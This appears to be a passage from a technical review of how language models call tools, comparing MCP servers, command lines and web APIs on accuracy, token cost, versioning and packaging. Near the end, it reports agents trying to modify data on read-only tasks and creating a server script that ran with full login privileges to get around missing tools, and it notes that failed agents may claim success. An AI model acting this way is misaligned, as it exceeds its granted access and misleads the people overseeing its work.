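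Large models still sometimes invent tools. When Peng and colleagues collected coding examples from Qwen3.5-397B in a client called OpenHands, the model occasionally called tools that the client didn't offer. The researchers discarded those examples before training on the rest. A client could record such calls and rename only the tools that the model keeps getting wrong, which would be much less work than renaming everything and would keep the names that already work.

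PA-Tool derives each name from the tool's current description. If a tool were repurposed, it would get a new name when the client ran the procedure again, so a familiar name could no longer contradict the description. PA-Tool's tests didn't measure this advantage over ordinary names. But if the description is wrong, PA-Tool will produce a wrong name that sounds natural.

### Rewritten descriptions

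A plugin author can also improve the description without changing the name. The study of faults in MCP servers found that this had a large effect, but it used GPT-4o-mini, which is also from 2024. The cost and speed tests in *One Task, Many Interfaces* provide an indirect check on newer models, because the correct answer in those tests depends on a fact that appears only in the description.

When the user asked for a cheaper or faster tool, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B made the right call in 24.2% of cases with the real names. Qwen3.5-4B did so in 83.1%, just below its score on the unchanged tasks. The newer model can use a fact in the description when the request makes it relevant. When the user stated no preference, its score fell to 55.3%.

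The wording of that fact hardly mattered. Qwen3.5-4B scored 83.5% when the price appeared as a short label such as "Cost: $0.010/call" and 83.2% when it appeared as a phrase in ordinary English. For speed, the figures were 84.6% and 84.0%. Rewording sentences that are already clear is therefore unlikely to help a current model much. Adding a missing fact can still help, because the model may have no other way to learn, for example, that `create_order` charges the customer's card at once.

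For the same reason, shortening a description to save tokens is risky unless the author knows which facts the model needs.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that PA-Tool's renaming brought further gains when combined with improved descriptions. The renaming also helped when the model's output was restricted to valid calls. Both results are again for small models.

### Choosing a tool in plain language

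A client can also let the model choose tools without writing a structured call. The client describes the tools in prose and prompts the model to name the ones the request needs. The model might answer, "I should check the stock first, then order two copies." A program, or a second run of a model, then turns this answer into calls to `check_stock` and `create_order`. The first run only has to choose the tools, and the method works even with a model that was not trained to make tool calls.

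The method helps only with mistakes of form, which the newer Qwen models in the schema-bias study rarely made. That study didn't test tool choices written in prose, but its results suggest that any advantage found on older models has mostly disappeared on newer ones.

The plain-language step can also introduce new errors. Something still has to extract the exact ISBN and number of copies from a sentence, and using a second model run for this costs money and may get them wrong. The model may also stop after its explanation without calling a tool. In one test, Tajdini and colleagues asked models to write a short record of every tool before deciding. Across about 30,000 attempts, the CIPR-trained Qwen3.5-4B failed to call any tool 388 times more often than the ordinarily trained version, because it was more likely to write the record and stop.

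So the extra step is hard to justify for a current model that makes structured calls reliably. It may still help a small local model that often produces broken JSON, or a model whose vendor never trained it to use tools.

### Who keeps the adapters up to date

None of these remedies changes the model's weights, but each needs maintenance, mostly by the client's developer.

| Remedy | Who maintains it | When the model changes | When a tool changes |
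|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Client developer | The same names work, but the developer should check that they don't lower accuracy | Software assigns names automatically |
| PA-Tool | Client developer | Generate all the names again | Generate names for the changed parts |
| Rewritten descriptions | Plugin author | Usually nothing, apart from a test | Edit the description |
| Choice in plain language | Client developer | Check that the software still understands the answers | Update the list of tools |

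PA-Tool is the only one of the four that must be redone for each model, because the model itself generates the names. The work is automatic, but a plugin with 40 tools and four arguments per tool has 200 names, and at 32 attempts per name the model has to run 6,400 times. The answers are short and the client can store them, so this is reasonable for a company that runs one small model for a year. It makes less sense for a client that offers a dozen models and replaces them every few months.

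A renaming adapter also has to change more than the schema. Tajdini and colleagues apply the same renaming to the request and the earlier conversation, and a client would have to extend it to Agent Skills and error messages. The client should restore the original names in anything it shows to people. A customer approving a purchase should see `create_order`, because she can't tell from `function_01` what the tool will do with her card.

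## Are command lines and ordinary documentation enough without a protocol?

The adapters in the previous section all start from a tool schema. Many clients, especially those for programmers, also let the model enter text commands in a shell, the program that runs them. Through the shell, the model can use any installed command-line interface (CLI), such as GitHub's `gh`. If that works well enough, a service like GitHub may not need an MCP server.

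Programmers were already making this argument in 2025. *Tools: Code Is All You Need* (Ronacher, 2025) objected that MCP took up too much context and that its tools combined badly, because the model had to carry each result to the next tool itself. The dispute intensified in 2026. In January, Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, wrote "mcp were a mistake. bash is better." (Bash is a common shell.) Eric Holmes then published a widely shared post arguing that agents do better with CLIs. Even *MCP Isn't Dead. We're Just Early*, a reply to Holmes, concedes that the servers of the time were rough. Its author's Mac had become very slow because of more than 100 leftover processes from MCP servers.

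### What the model already knows

To open a pull request on GitHub, which proposes a change to a project's code, a model can write this:

```text
gh pr create --title "Fix postage total" --body "Adds the missing tax"
```

A language model needs no schema for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, because its training data included manuals, tutorials and years of questions and answers about command-line programs. Steinberger argues that training data contains far less tool-schema syntax, which is recent and which models mostly learn late in training.

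Steinberger's answer for an unfamiliar program is that the model can read its help text. Suppose the bookshop published a CLI. The model might run these three commands, which start with a dollar sign:

```text
$ bookshop --help
  search    Find titles
  order     Order one title
  cancel    Cancel an order

$ bookshop order --help
  Order one title. Charges the customer's saved card at once.
  --isbn       13 digits, no hyphens
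  --copies     whole number
  --delivery   post or collect

$ bookshop order --isbn 9780140449136 --copies 2 --delivery collect
```

The second help page has the same content as the `create_order` schema, in a different notation. *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) makes this point with a flight-search tool. It argues for always choosing the CLI for programs that models know well, such as `git` and `curl`, but finds little advantage in doing so for a program that a company has just written. Someone must still tell the model that the program exists, usually in an instruction file, and the model then needs several turns to read the help pages.

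In *MCP vs CLI*, Zechner (2025), who prefers CLIs, describes building a program for controlling other terminal programs and giving it both an MCP server and a CLI. The MCP server supplied its own description, so he only had to add a few hints. For the CLI, he had to write a longer explanation of the commands.

Some services have no CLI to explain. Some clients also have no shell, and Zechner notes that MCP servers are then the only option.

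### One user or a whole company

*MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* distinguishes between local and remote MCP servers, which critics often treat as one. It argues that there is little reason to run an MCP server on the user's own computer when a simple CLI would do, but that a company can keep its database passwords and API keys on a remote server. Each developer logs in to that server, and when one leaves, the company revokes a single login. The company can also record which tools fail and correct them for everybody at once, whereas a CLI has to be updated on every computer.

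*Skills, CLIs, and MCP* recommends CLIs when an assistant runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's existing logins.

*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) makes the strongest claims for MCP in companies. It compares the two on 14 points and gives nine to MCP, three to CLIs and two to neither. But it assumes that a CLI comes with unrestricted shell access, while MCP comes with a properly configured server. This decides several of the points in advance, such as access control and the damage a mistake can do. The paper's estimate that MCP becomes cheaper above about five users comes from a cost model, not from measurements.

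They recommend CLIs for a developer's local work and MCP wherever a company needs to control access. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*, Nick Cooper of OpenAI similarly says, "You clearly want both."

### How schemas run up a token bill

A model keeps nothing between requests, so the client has to resend the tool schemas with each one. The table below is illustrative and assumes 200 tokens per schema and a task that takes 20 requests. The 44 tools match the number on GitHub's official MCP server when researchers tested it in August 2026.

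| What the client sends | Tokens per request | Tokens in 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 schemas | 8,800 | 176,000 |
| Two search tools, plus four schemas loaded at the start | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| One schema for a shell | 200 | 4,000 |

The first row shows the critics' case, which uses 44 × 200 × 20 = 176,000 input tokens before the model reads any of the task.

Caching makes this much cheaper. Model vendors charge less for text they have recently processed, often about a tenth of the normal price. If the vendor charges full price for the first 8,800 tokens and a tenth for each of the next 19 copies, the bill equals 8,800 + 19 × 880 = 25,520 tokens at full price. The schemas still take up the same space in the context, though, and can distract the model.

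Loading tools on demand, as in the second row, reduces both the price and the context space used. The client shows the model only two tools, one that finds and describes other tools and one that runs a tool by name. To open a pull request, for example, the model uses the first to find a suitable tool and get its schema, then uses the second to run it. Malik and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of tokens a GitHub server with 80 tools initially uses from about 55,000 to 170.

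Loading tools on demand saves tokens, but each search adds a step and may miss the right tool, as it often did in Rai's experiment. With an unfamiliar CLI, the model also has to find and read a help page, so on-demand loading removes most of the difference in tokens between MCP and that CLI. A CLI that the model already knows still uses fewer tokens.

### One GitHub task in seven clients

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) measured what agents spent on the same job in a private GitHub repository. Each agent had to find a particular issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and report how many files a directory contained. The researchers then checked the repository themselves, because an agent that has failed may still report success.

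The experiment used seven clients and five models, though not in every combination. Five clients support MCP, and the researchers ran these both with GitHub's MCP server and with only a shell and `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and don't support MCP. Of 46 runs in the main experiment, 40 completed the job. Here are the median input tokens for those runs.

| Client | CLI only | With MCP server | MCP ÷ CLI |
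|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 16.09 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 0.84 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 0.95 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 0.57 |

The two medians in each row can come from different models, so the fairest comparison is between MCP and CLI runs with the same client and model. Both runs succeeded in 13 such pairs. The ratio of MCP to CLI tokens ranged from 0.43 to 29.06, with a median of 0.93. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 had the lowest ratio, using less than half as many tokens with MCP as with the CLI. Codex with a small Qwen model had the highest. It made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens with MCP, compared with about 83,000 tokens through the CLI.

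When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical runs on the models they hosted themselves, the highest token count for a configuration was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and in one case 5.4 times. Nine of the 13 ratios between the two interfaces fall between 0.61 and 1.30, so chance could easily explain them. The experiment doesn't show that either interface generally uses fewer tokens.

MCP adds 44 schemas to each request but can still use fewer tokens overall, and the records of individual runs suggest this is because the model makes fewer requests. In Claude Code and opencode, the model made fewer tool calls with MCP in all five pairs that completed. Sonnet 5, for instance, needed eight calls instead of 14. In Codex, the model made more calls with MCP, so token use rose because requests were both larger and more numerous.

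### The client matters more

The differences between clients were much larger and more consistent. With no MCP server attached, the median run in Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as the median run in pi. Part of that gap comes from the models, since one of Claude Code's two completed runs used Sonnet 5, which no other client ran. But clients also differed widely with the same model. GLM-5.2 used 13,588 tokens in pi and 322,868 in qwen-code, about 24 times as many, to finish the same job.

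Clients also send schemas for their own tools. Claude Code sends 27, and its requests start at around 22,000 tokens before they include anything about the task. Across a dozen requests, this would account for most of the 278,455 tokens that it used with GLM-5.2 and no MCP server. At least for a job this narrow, removing the MCP server would reduce token use only a little, and choosing a smaller client would reduce it much more. A general-purpose client may need those tools for other work.

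Hermes is the only one of the five clients that loads MCP tools on demand. With the MCP server, it used a median of 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for the four clients that sent all 44 schemas every time. This threefold difference overstates the benefit of on-demand loading, because Hermes also used fewer tokens than most of the others when no MCP server was attached. A better test would switch on-demand loading on and off within one client.

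Runs with MCP and runs with CLIs failed equally often, three of 19 in each group. Failed runs accounted for 12.9% of the money spent with MCP and 2.2% of the money spent with CLIs because the three MCP failures happened to be more expensive, at 41 cents in total compared with six cents. In the repeat runs, 25 of 29 succeeded with each, though one combination, qwen-code with GLM-5.2 and the MCP server, failed all four times. The difference in spending is based on only six failures, too few to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

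### Why practitioners' estimates disagree

In published estimates, MCP uses from about three to 35 times as many tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues point out that each estimate came from a different client and task, and that the source of the 35-fold figure attributed it to large tool catalogues and many calls. Even small differences in assumptions can change the total substantially because they multiply. With Malik and colleagues' figures of 80 tools at 700 tokens each, the 20-request illustration comes to 1.12 million tokens instead of 176,000, although both totals are for a GitHub server.

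Some comparisons may not measure MCP, because agents connected to a server can still use the shell. In a separate trial of 21 runs with GitHub's server connected, the agents used only its tools in six. In some of the others, they did the whole job through the shell, and the server's schemas remained in the context unused. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, so for the main experiment the researchers removed the login that `gh` needed whenever they were testing MCP.

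Setup mistakes can distort the result too. One client started the MCP server with the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, so GitHub refused every call. The run looked like an ordinary failure until the researchers read the agent's closing message. Counting it would have raised the share of MCP spending that went to failed runs from 12.9% to over 40%.

### The same actions in two notations

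The GitHub experiment compared two complete products, and `gh` doesn't offer exactly the same operations as GitHub's MCP server. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed that difference. They wrote one list of actions for each of three simulated environments and generated both interfaces from it. In a household, for example, the model could go to a desk in either of these ways:

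```text
MCP:  {"name": "alfworld__go", "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}
CLI:  bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'
```

Software translated both into the same action and ran it the same way. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores, 134 tasks), WebShop (online shopping, 100 tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments, 100 tasks). The table gives each model's score out of 100.

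| Model | ALFWorld CLI | ALFWorld MCP | WebShop CLI | WebShop MCP | ScienceWorld CLI | ScienceWorld MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
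| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

The CLI did better in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B had by far the largest gap, scoring 56.7 with the CLI and 20.1 with MCP in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the same model did better with MCP, 64.4 to 59.5. With MCP, it used 55,000 more tokens per task in ALFWorld but 35,000 fewer in WebShop.

Malformed calls don't easily explain the drop in ALFWorld, because 22.6% of the model's attempts failed with each notation. The model more likely chose worse actions. Across all the models, Shi and colleagues found that the two runs of a task diverged 94.3% of the time, usually near the start and mostly because the model picked a different action. But almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's first step, so runs using two wordings of the same notation might also diverge often.

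Most of the other gaps are under seven points, and with about 100 tasks per environment, some of these could be due to chance. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored highest in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and its scores never differed by more than four points. The other five models date from 2025.

The experiment also leaves out the CLI's main advantage, familiarity from training, because `bench` is an invented program whose commands no model could have learned. The results concern the form of a command and provide little evidence about how well models use `git` or `gh`.

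Punctuation inside quoted text can break a command, a problem that JSON mostly avoids. In one WebShop task, a model searched for `'men's dress shirts …'`, and the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text early. The software rejected the command, and the model tried again without the apostrophe. That run eventually failed, while the same model completed the task with MCP. Across WebShop, all six models had a smaller share of failed attempts with MCP, by 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

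The client can repair such mistakes without letting the model change its intended action. After a failed call, Shi and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash restate the intended action in a neutral format. Software checked that the action was possible, and the model then rewrote only the call. This raised scores in all three environments, by 0.8 to 6.7 points with commands and by 4.4 to 9.0 with MCP.

### Agents with only a web API

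A service without a CLI may still have a web API, which a model can call directly with a general program such as `curl`. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at ServiceNow tested this on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow (technical support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company accounts and stock).

They compared four kinds of access. One agent used an existing open-source MCP server for each system, another used a web browser, and a third used a terminal with the address and login for the API. The fourth had only one generic tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which could send any request to the API. None of the agents received documentation in this comparison.

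| Access | Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing MCP server | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One generic API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

MCP did badly in this comparison, largely because the servers lacked the necessary tools. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools but lacked those needed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering from the catalogue. On the tasks that every agent could in principle do, Sonnet's score with MCP was higher, at 51.6%, but still well below the terminal's 72.7%. Tools also often accepted only a few of the fields that the API allowed. MCP came closest to the terminal on ERPNext, whose server had just seven tools, but these could create, read and update any kind of record.

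The last row of the table matters most for the dispute because it shows that a single flexible tool did as well as a terminal. The advantage therefore didn't come from the terminal itself. A developer could offer the same `api_call` tool through an MCP server, and Bechard and colleagues say that their results are evidence against large sets of narrow tools, not against the protocol.

Using one tool for everything worked very well, even though merging tools badly hurt performance in the schema-variant experiments. This is probably because web APIs follow conventions that are common in models' training data, while the simulated services in those experiments had their own rules.

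Sonnet cost slightly less per attempt with MCP than with a terminal, but more per completed task. Each completed task cost about $1.55 with MCP ($0.51 per attempt ÷ a completion rate of 0.329) and about $0.77 with the terminal.

Smaller models also completed more tasks with a terminal than with MCP. Qwen3.6-27B completed 54.5% of the tasks with a terminal and 31.9% with MCP, and Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% with a terminal and 23.4% with MCP.

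### Does documentation help?

Bechard and colleagues then gave the terminal agents a local copy of each system's official documentation. The documentation made almost no difference overall. Sonnet went from 72.7% to 71.8%, and Opus from 78.7% to 79.2%.

Sonnet's average includes opposite effects, a 6.3-point drop in success rate on ServiceNow and a 4.7-point rise on ERPNext. ServiceNow's documentation runs to 61,000 pages, written mostly for people who click through the website, and its API pages list every operation without indicating which one suits a common task. The model used many of its calls to read documentation. ERPNext's pages each cover one kind of record and how to create it, which is close to what the model needs to make a call.

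ERPNext is also less widely used, so the models probably knew less about it to begin with. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't test a service that models have never encountered, where documentation would matter most.

Notes that the model wrote for itself were more useful. When Sonnet could save what it had learned and reread it in later tasks, its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext and 3.4 on ServiceNow, where the average cost also fell by 43.7%. Most of the text described traps. One note recorded that a field called `so_required`, when set to 1, allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what its name suggests. Several covered problems with quotation marks in shell commands, which had also spoiled the search for men's shirts.

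### What else a free hand allows

Cooper advises against giving a model direct access to an existing API, because writing an MCP server or a CLI makes the developer decide what users want. Bechard and colleagues' generic tool did very well without following this advice, but most of their tasks took only a few API calls in a single system. A more selective design might do better on longer tasks.

Direct access also gives the model more opportunity to do things nobody requested. On tasks that only required retrieving information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for the MCP agents. In one task, the agent only had to read an access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tested tried to replace it.

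Narrow tools don't reliably restrict an agent either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script on the server, and the script ran with all the login's privileges. Bechard and colleagues therefore want companies to limit the login's privileges, as the `events:read` token limited the calendar assistant. A list of permitted commands is a much weaker limit, because an agent allowed to use `curl` can reach the whole API.

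Success rates near 80% also fall short of what a company needs for unsupervised work. Each ServiceNow task type came in ten versions with different names and values. With a terminal, Opus succeeded on all ten versions for 40.6% of the task types, and Sonnet for only 9.1%. With MCP, neither model succeeded on all ten versions of any task type.

### When each route does better

| Situation | Better route | Main reason |
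|---|---|---|
| A well-known program on the user's own computer | CLI | The model already knows it, and the user has already logged in |
| A well-known web API and a login with narrow permissions | A terminal or one generic API tool | The model can reach every operation and field |
| A client without a shell | MCP | The model has no way to run a CLI |
| A company sharing access among many people | Remote MCP server | Keys stay on the server, and the company can revoke and record each person's use |
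| A large set of tools, few of which any task needs | MCP with on-demand loading, or a CLI with good help text | The model reads only the descriptions it needs |
| A new or obscure service | Whichever has the better description | The model has to learn the service either way |

A client can mix these routes, for example by using `gh` for GitHub and a remote MCP server for the company's customer database. It can also keep a shell and add a few structured tools. Xu and colleagues compared five alternatives to a plain shell in coding tests, and only the separate file tools made all three models more consistent.

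For a new internal service, the evidence from ERPNext favours a short guide organised by task over a complete reference manual. The developer can put that guide in an MCP tool's description, a CLI's help text or an Agent Skill.

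## What fragmentation does each choice produce?

A client that mixes command lines, MCP servers and web APIs has to handle three sets of conventions. Using only one of them still leaves differences elsewhere. Without a shared protocol, the differences are mainly in how model vendors format tool calls and in the services' own interfaces. With MCP, they are in its versions, its optional parts and the packages that developers wrap around servers.

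### One tool, three vendors

Here is the bookshop's `check_stock` tool as a client would present it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by each model's call and the client's reply. The vendors had settled on these formats by 2025, and `SCHEMA` stands for the description of the `isbn` argument.

```text
OpenAI
  tool    {"type": "function", "name": "check_stock",
           "description": "Number of copies on the shelf.",
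           "parameters": SCHEMA, "strict": true}
  call    {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "c1",
           "name": "check_stock",
           "arguments": "{\"isbn\": \"9780140449136\"}"}
  result  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c1",
           "output": "4"}

Anthropic
  tool    {"name": "check_stock",
           "description": "Number of copies on the shelf.",
           "input_schema": SCHEMA}
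  call    {"type": "tool_use", "id": "c1", "name": "check_stock",
           "input": {"isbn": "9780140449136"}}
  result  {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "c1",
           "content": "4"}

Google
  tool    {"functionDeclarations": [{"name": "check_stock",
           "description": "Number of copies on the shelf.",
           "parameters": SCHEMA}]}
  call    {"functionCall": {"name": "check_stock",
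           "args": {"isbn": "9780140449136"}}}
  result  {"functionResponse": {"name": "check_stock",
           "response": {"copies": 4}}}
```

OpenAI sends the arguments as a string that the client has to decode, while the other two send a structured object. A short program can convert between all three without a model. MCP doesn't remove these differences, because it operates only between the client and the server.

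The schemas cause more trouble. In an earlier example, the bookshop used the keywords `if` and `then` to require an address for posted orders. OpenAI's strict mode, as documented in 2025, accepts neither keyword. A client can turn strict mode off, or move the rule into the description and leave the server to reject bad orders. Strict mode also requires the line `"additionalProperties": false`, which had no equivalent in Google's original schema notation, though Google later added a field for ordinary JSON Schema. MCP allowed every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, which widened the gap between what a server may publish and what a vendor accepts.

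Open models add further formats, because each family is trained to write tool calls in its own markup. Many Qwen models write JSON between a pair of tags, while Mistral's models put a marker in front of a list of calls. Programs such as vLLM, which run open models, therefore include a separate parser for each family. With the wrong parser, the call reaches the client as ordinary text and the tool doesn't run.

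A common layer over all these vendors can represent only what they have in common. Willison maintains a Python library called LLM that covers dozens of vendors. Willison (2026) reports that some vendors had added features the library couldn't express, such as running tools on the vendor's servers, so he had to redesign it.

Developers also tune their tools to one model, with or without a protocol. PA-Tool's names suit only the model that generated them, and one model can fail to use a merged schema that another handles well.

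### The break of July 2026

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) versioning guide, each version is named by the date of the last change that broke compatibility, so compatible additions don't produce a new version. Some breaks were small, such as the removal in June 2025 of batching, which had been added that March and let a client put several requests into one message. The version of 28 July 2026 made a larger break by removing sessions and the handshake that had started every connection.

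Whether a client and a server can still work together depends on what each supports.

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | Old protocol only | Works as before |
| Old protocol only | New protocol only | Fails, because the server no longer accepts the handshake |
| New protocol only | Old protocol only | Fails, because the client no longer sends one |
| New protocol, with fallback | Old protocol only | Works after one extra request |
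| Either | Both | Works |

A client sends `server/discover` and falls back to the old handshake if the server doesn't offer the new version. The official PHP library does this by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* guide for that library. The Ruby library serves old and new clients side by side. In the TypeScript library, a developer can instead pin the client to the new version, and the client then stops with the error `ERA_NEGOTIATION_FAILED` if the server is older.

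Some developers had to change their code for the new version, although GitHub (2026), whose own server supported it five days before its release, told developers that they didn't need to do anything because the main official libraries had stayed compatible. Anyone who had built on the experimental version of Tasks, the feature for long jobs, had to rewrite that code. A program that recognised a missing resource by the error code −32002 now has to look for −32602.

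Lost connections can also cause duplicate orders. Under the old rules, a client could resume a response that broke off halfway. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, it must now send the request again with a new id. If the shop had already placed the order, the customer could get it twice.

### Who has moved

Few servers seem to have changed over by November 2026. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on a random sample of addresses from an MCP registry. Where the tests could establish which version a server supported, most supported only the old one. The study recommends that clients keep the fallback if they need to reach the whole sample. However, a random sample counts an abandoned hobby project as much as GitHub's server, so the new version's share of calls may be much higher.

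Some clients were also slow to adopt the new version. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its products on release day. At the end of August, OpenAI's coding client Codex CLI used the new version only if the user switched it on for each server, according to Vaughan (2026) in *MCP 2026-07-28*.

Much of the existing code predates the change. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 MCP-related repositories on GitHub and found that growth peaked in March 2026, four months before the release. Many repository owners have little reason to update a server that still works.

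### A year's notice, from now on

The July release of the Model Context Protocol also introduced a rule for retiring features. A proposal must give the reason and explain how to migrate, and the feature then stays in the protocol for at least twelve months. The policy allows a shorter period, at least 90 days, only for an active security risk that nobody can fix in place.

Three features are now deprecated: Roots, which tells a server which folders it may use; Sampling, which lets a server use the client's model; and Logging. Their one-year notice period ends on 28 July 2027. The next version after that is planned for 28 September 2027, so developers have at least 14 months before the features are removed.

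MCP's maintainers removed sessions and the handshake without such notice. Both were in the November 2025 version but not in the next one, eight months later. The final candidate gave developers ten weeks to prepare. The maintainers describe this as a foundational change that needed a clean break and say they don't expect to repeat it. As of the July release, they had not removed any feature under the new rule, so the rule is untested.

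The rule has a gap, which is noted in its own text. It governs the specification, but most developers use the protocol through a library. If a library supports only the latest version, a developer who rarely updates could jump from a version before the warning to one after the removal. Developers who write their own implementation and don't read the changelog get no warning.

Conformance tests are the other safeguard. A proposal that changes the protocol can't become final until the shared test suite contains a matching test. The project also uses the suite to grade its official libraries, and the Ruby library passes every test. Shared tests make it less likely that two libraries will implement a rule differently. But a library's results don't show whether a server whose developer wrote the messages by hand follows the protocol, or whether `create_order` works as described.

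### The same version, different clients

Two programs on the same version of the protocol may still support different features. Tasks, MCP Apps and company-managed login are optional extensions, so a server that uses all three could meet 2³ = 8 kinds of client. If one side lacks an extension, the Model Context Protocol specification requires the other to fall back to basic behaviour or return an error. Without MCP Apps, the bookshop's page of book covers would become a text list, which is a smaller loss than not having Tasks for an hour-long job.

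Ordinary set-up problems are probably more common. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 open-source Python projects and found that 407, about 12%, concerned MCP itself. Of the 419 labels they gave these reports, 120 concerned how a client starts, configures or connects to a server, such as a wrong file path or a client and server that expected different transports. Only 17 concerned the language model. People may not report a model's mistakes to a server's developer, who can't fix them. But practitioners also rated a mismatch between a client's connection and a server's as the most severe kind of fault in the survey.

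Tools can also change while the protocol stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of 21,643 MCP servers. Among those with more than one version, half had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't keep old tool definitions, so a client can't look up how a tool was previously described. Silent changes were also associated with three times the odds of a serious security finding, though careless developers may be responsible for both.

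### A folder that several clients can open

*Agent Plugins 1.0.0*, published on 6 August 2026, is an attempt to remove the differences in packaging. Its format is a folder. The bookshop's might look like this:

```text
bookshop/
  plugin.json              the plugin's name and the format's version
  mcp.json                 where to find its MCP servers
  skills/
    order-books/
      SKILL.md             instructions for the model
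  com.example.client/      extras for one client
```

`plugin.json` can be two lines long because clients look for skills and servers in fixed places. Each client ignores folders meant for other clients. If a server fails to start, the client reports the failure and still loads the skills.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, first proposed the format and wrote it with four other companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*. Google joined them as a maintainer on the day the format was published, but Anthropic, which created both MCP and Agent Skills, did not.

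Each client still decides how to install and update plugins, what permissions to give them and which publishers to trust. In The Next Web, Dax Raad, a developer of programming tools, summed up the critics' view with the phrase "a thin standard". Raad expects the useful parts to end up in client-specific folders.

The experience of Context7, a plugin that gives models up-to-date programming documentation, partly bears this out. Its makers already maintained four versions, for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot. Gules, in *Agent Plugins Explained*, lists what they couldn't carry over to the shared format:

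- a command that users type to look up documentation
- a subagent that searches in a separate context, so that results don't fill up the main conversation
- a rule that Cursor always shows to the model
- login with an API key

The key is missing because a shared package is public and must not contain secrets, and the format gives clients no way to insert the user's own key into a request. A client that can't handle an OAuth login therefore can't use this version. The MCP server and the main instructions, which the plugin exists to provide, did carry over.

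The new format also hasn't replaced the old ones yet. Apache Magpie, a collection of 70 skills for people who run open-source projects, ships five manifests because no single one works everywhere. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each document their own format. Magpie also offers smaller packages for particular jobs, but they use links to files outside the package, which the shared format forbids. Claude Code users can install the security skills alone, which adds about 3,900 tokens to every session. Users of clients that rely on the shared format have to install all 70 skills, which adds about 21,700.

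### Rivals and neighbours

Several other standards have names or aims that make them sound like competitors to MCP. Most do a different job.

| Standard | What it connects | Relation to MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Plugins | A package and a client | Contains MCP settings |
| AI Catalog | A directory and a client | Can list MCP servers |
| A2A (Agent2Agent) | One agent and another | Mostly separate, with a growing overlap |
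| WebMCP | A web page and an agent in the browser | Competes where the user has the page open |
| N-ACT | A client and a web service's tools | Competes directly |

Google announced A2A in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. With A2A, a user's assistant could hand a task to the bookshop's own agent and exchange messages with it, for example to negotiate the price of 300 schoolbooks, whereas MCP would give the assistant tools to call. The two protocols are becoming more similar, though. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) makes messages between agents a priority, including ways to redirect a job while it is running.

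WebMCP, a proposed browser standard from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let the bookshop's page register `create_order` as a tool. An agent in the browser could then call it using the customer's existing login. That could replace an MCP server for a customer who is already on the page, but not for an assistant that works overnight with no browser open.

Rosenberg and White (2025), in *Normalized API for AI Agents Calling Tools (N-ACT)*, describe the only direct rival in the table. They submitted N-ACT to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards, but anyone can submit a draft there, and theirs expired in April 2026. A service would add two kinds of address to its existing web API:

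```text
GET  /tools                      list the tools
POST /tools/{toolID}:invoke      call one
```

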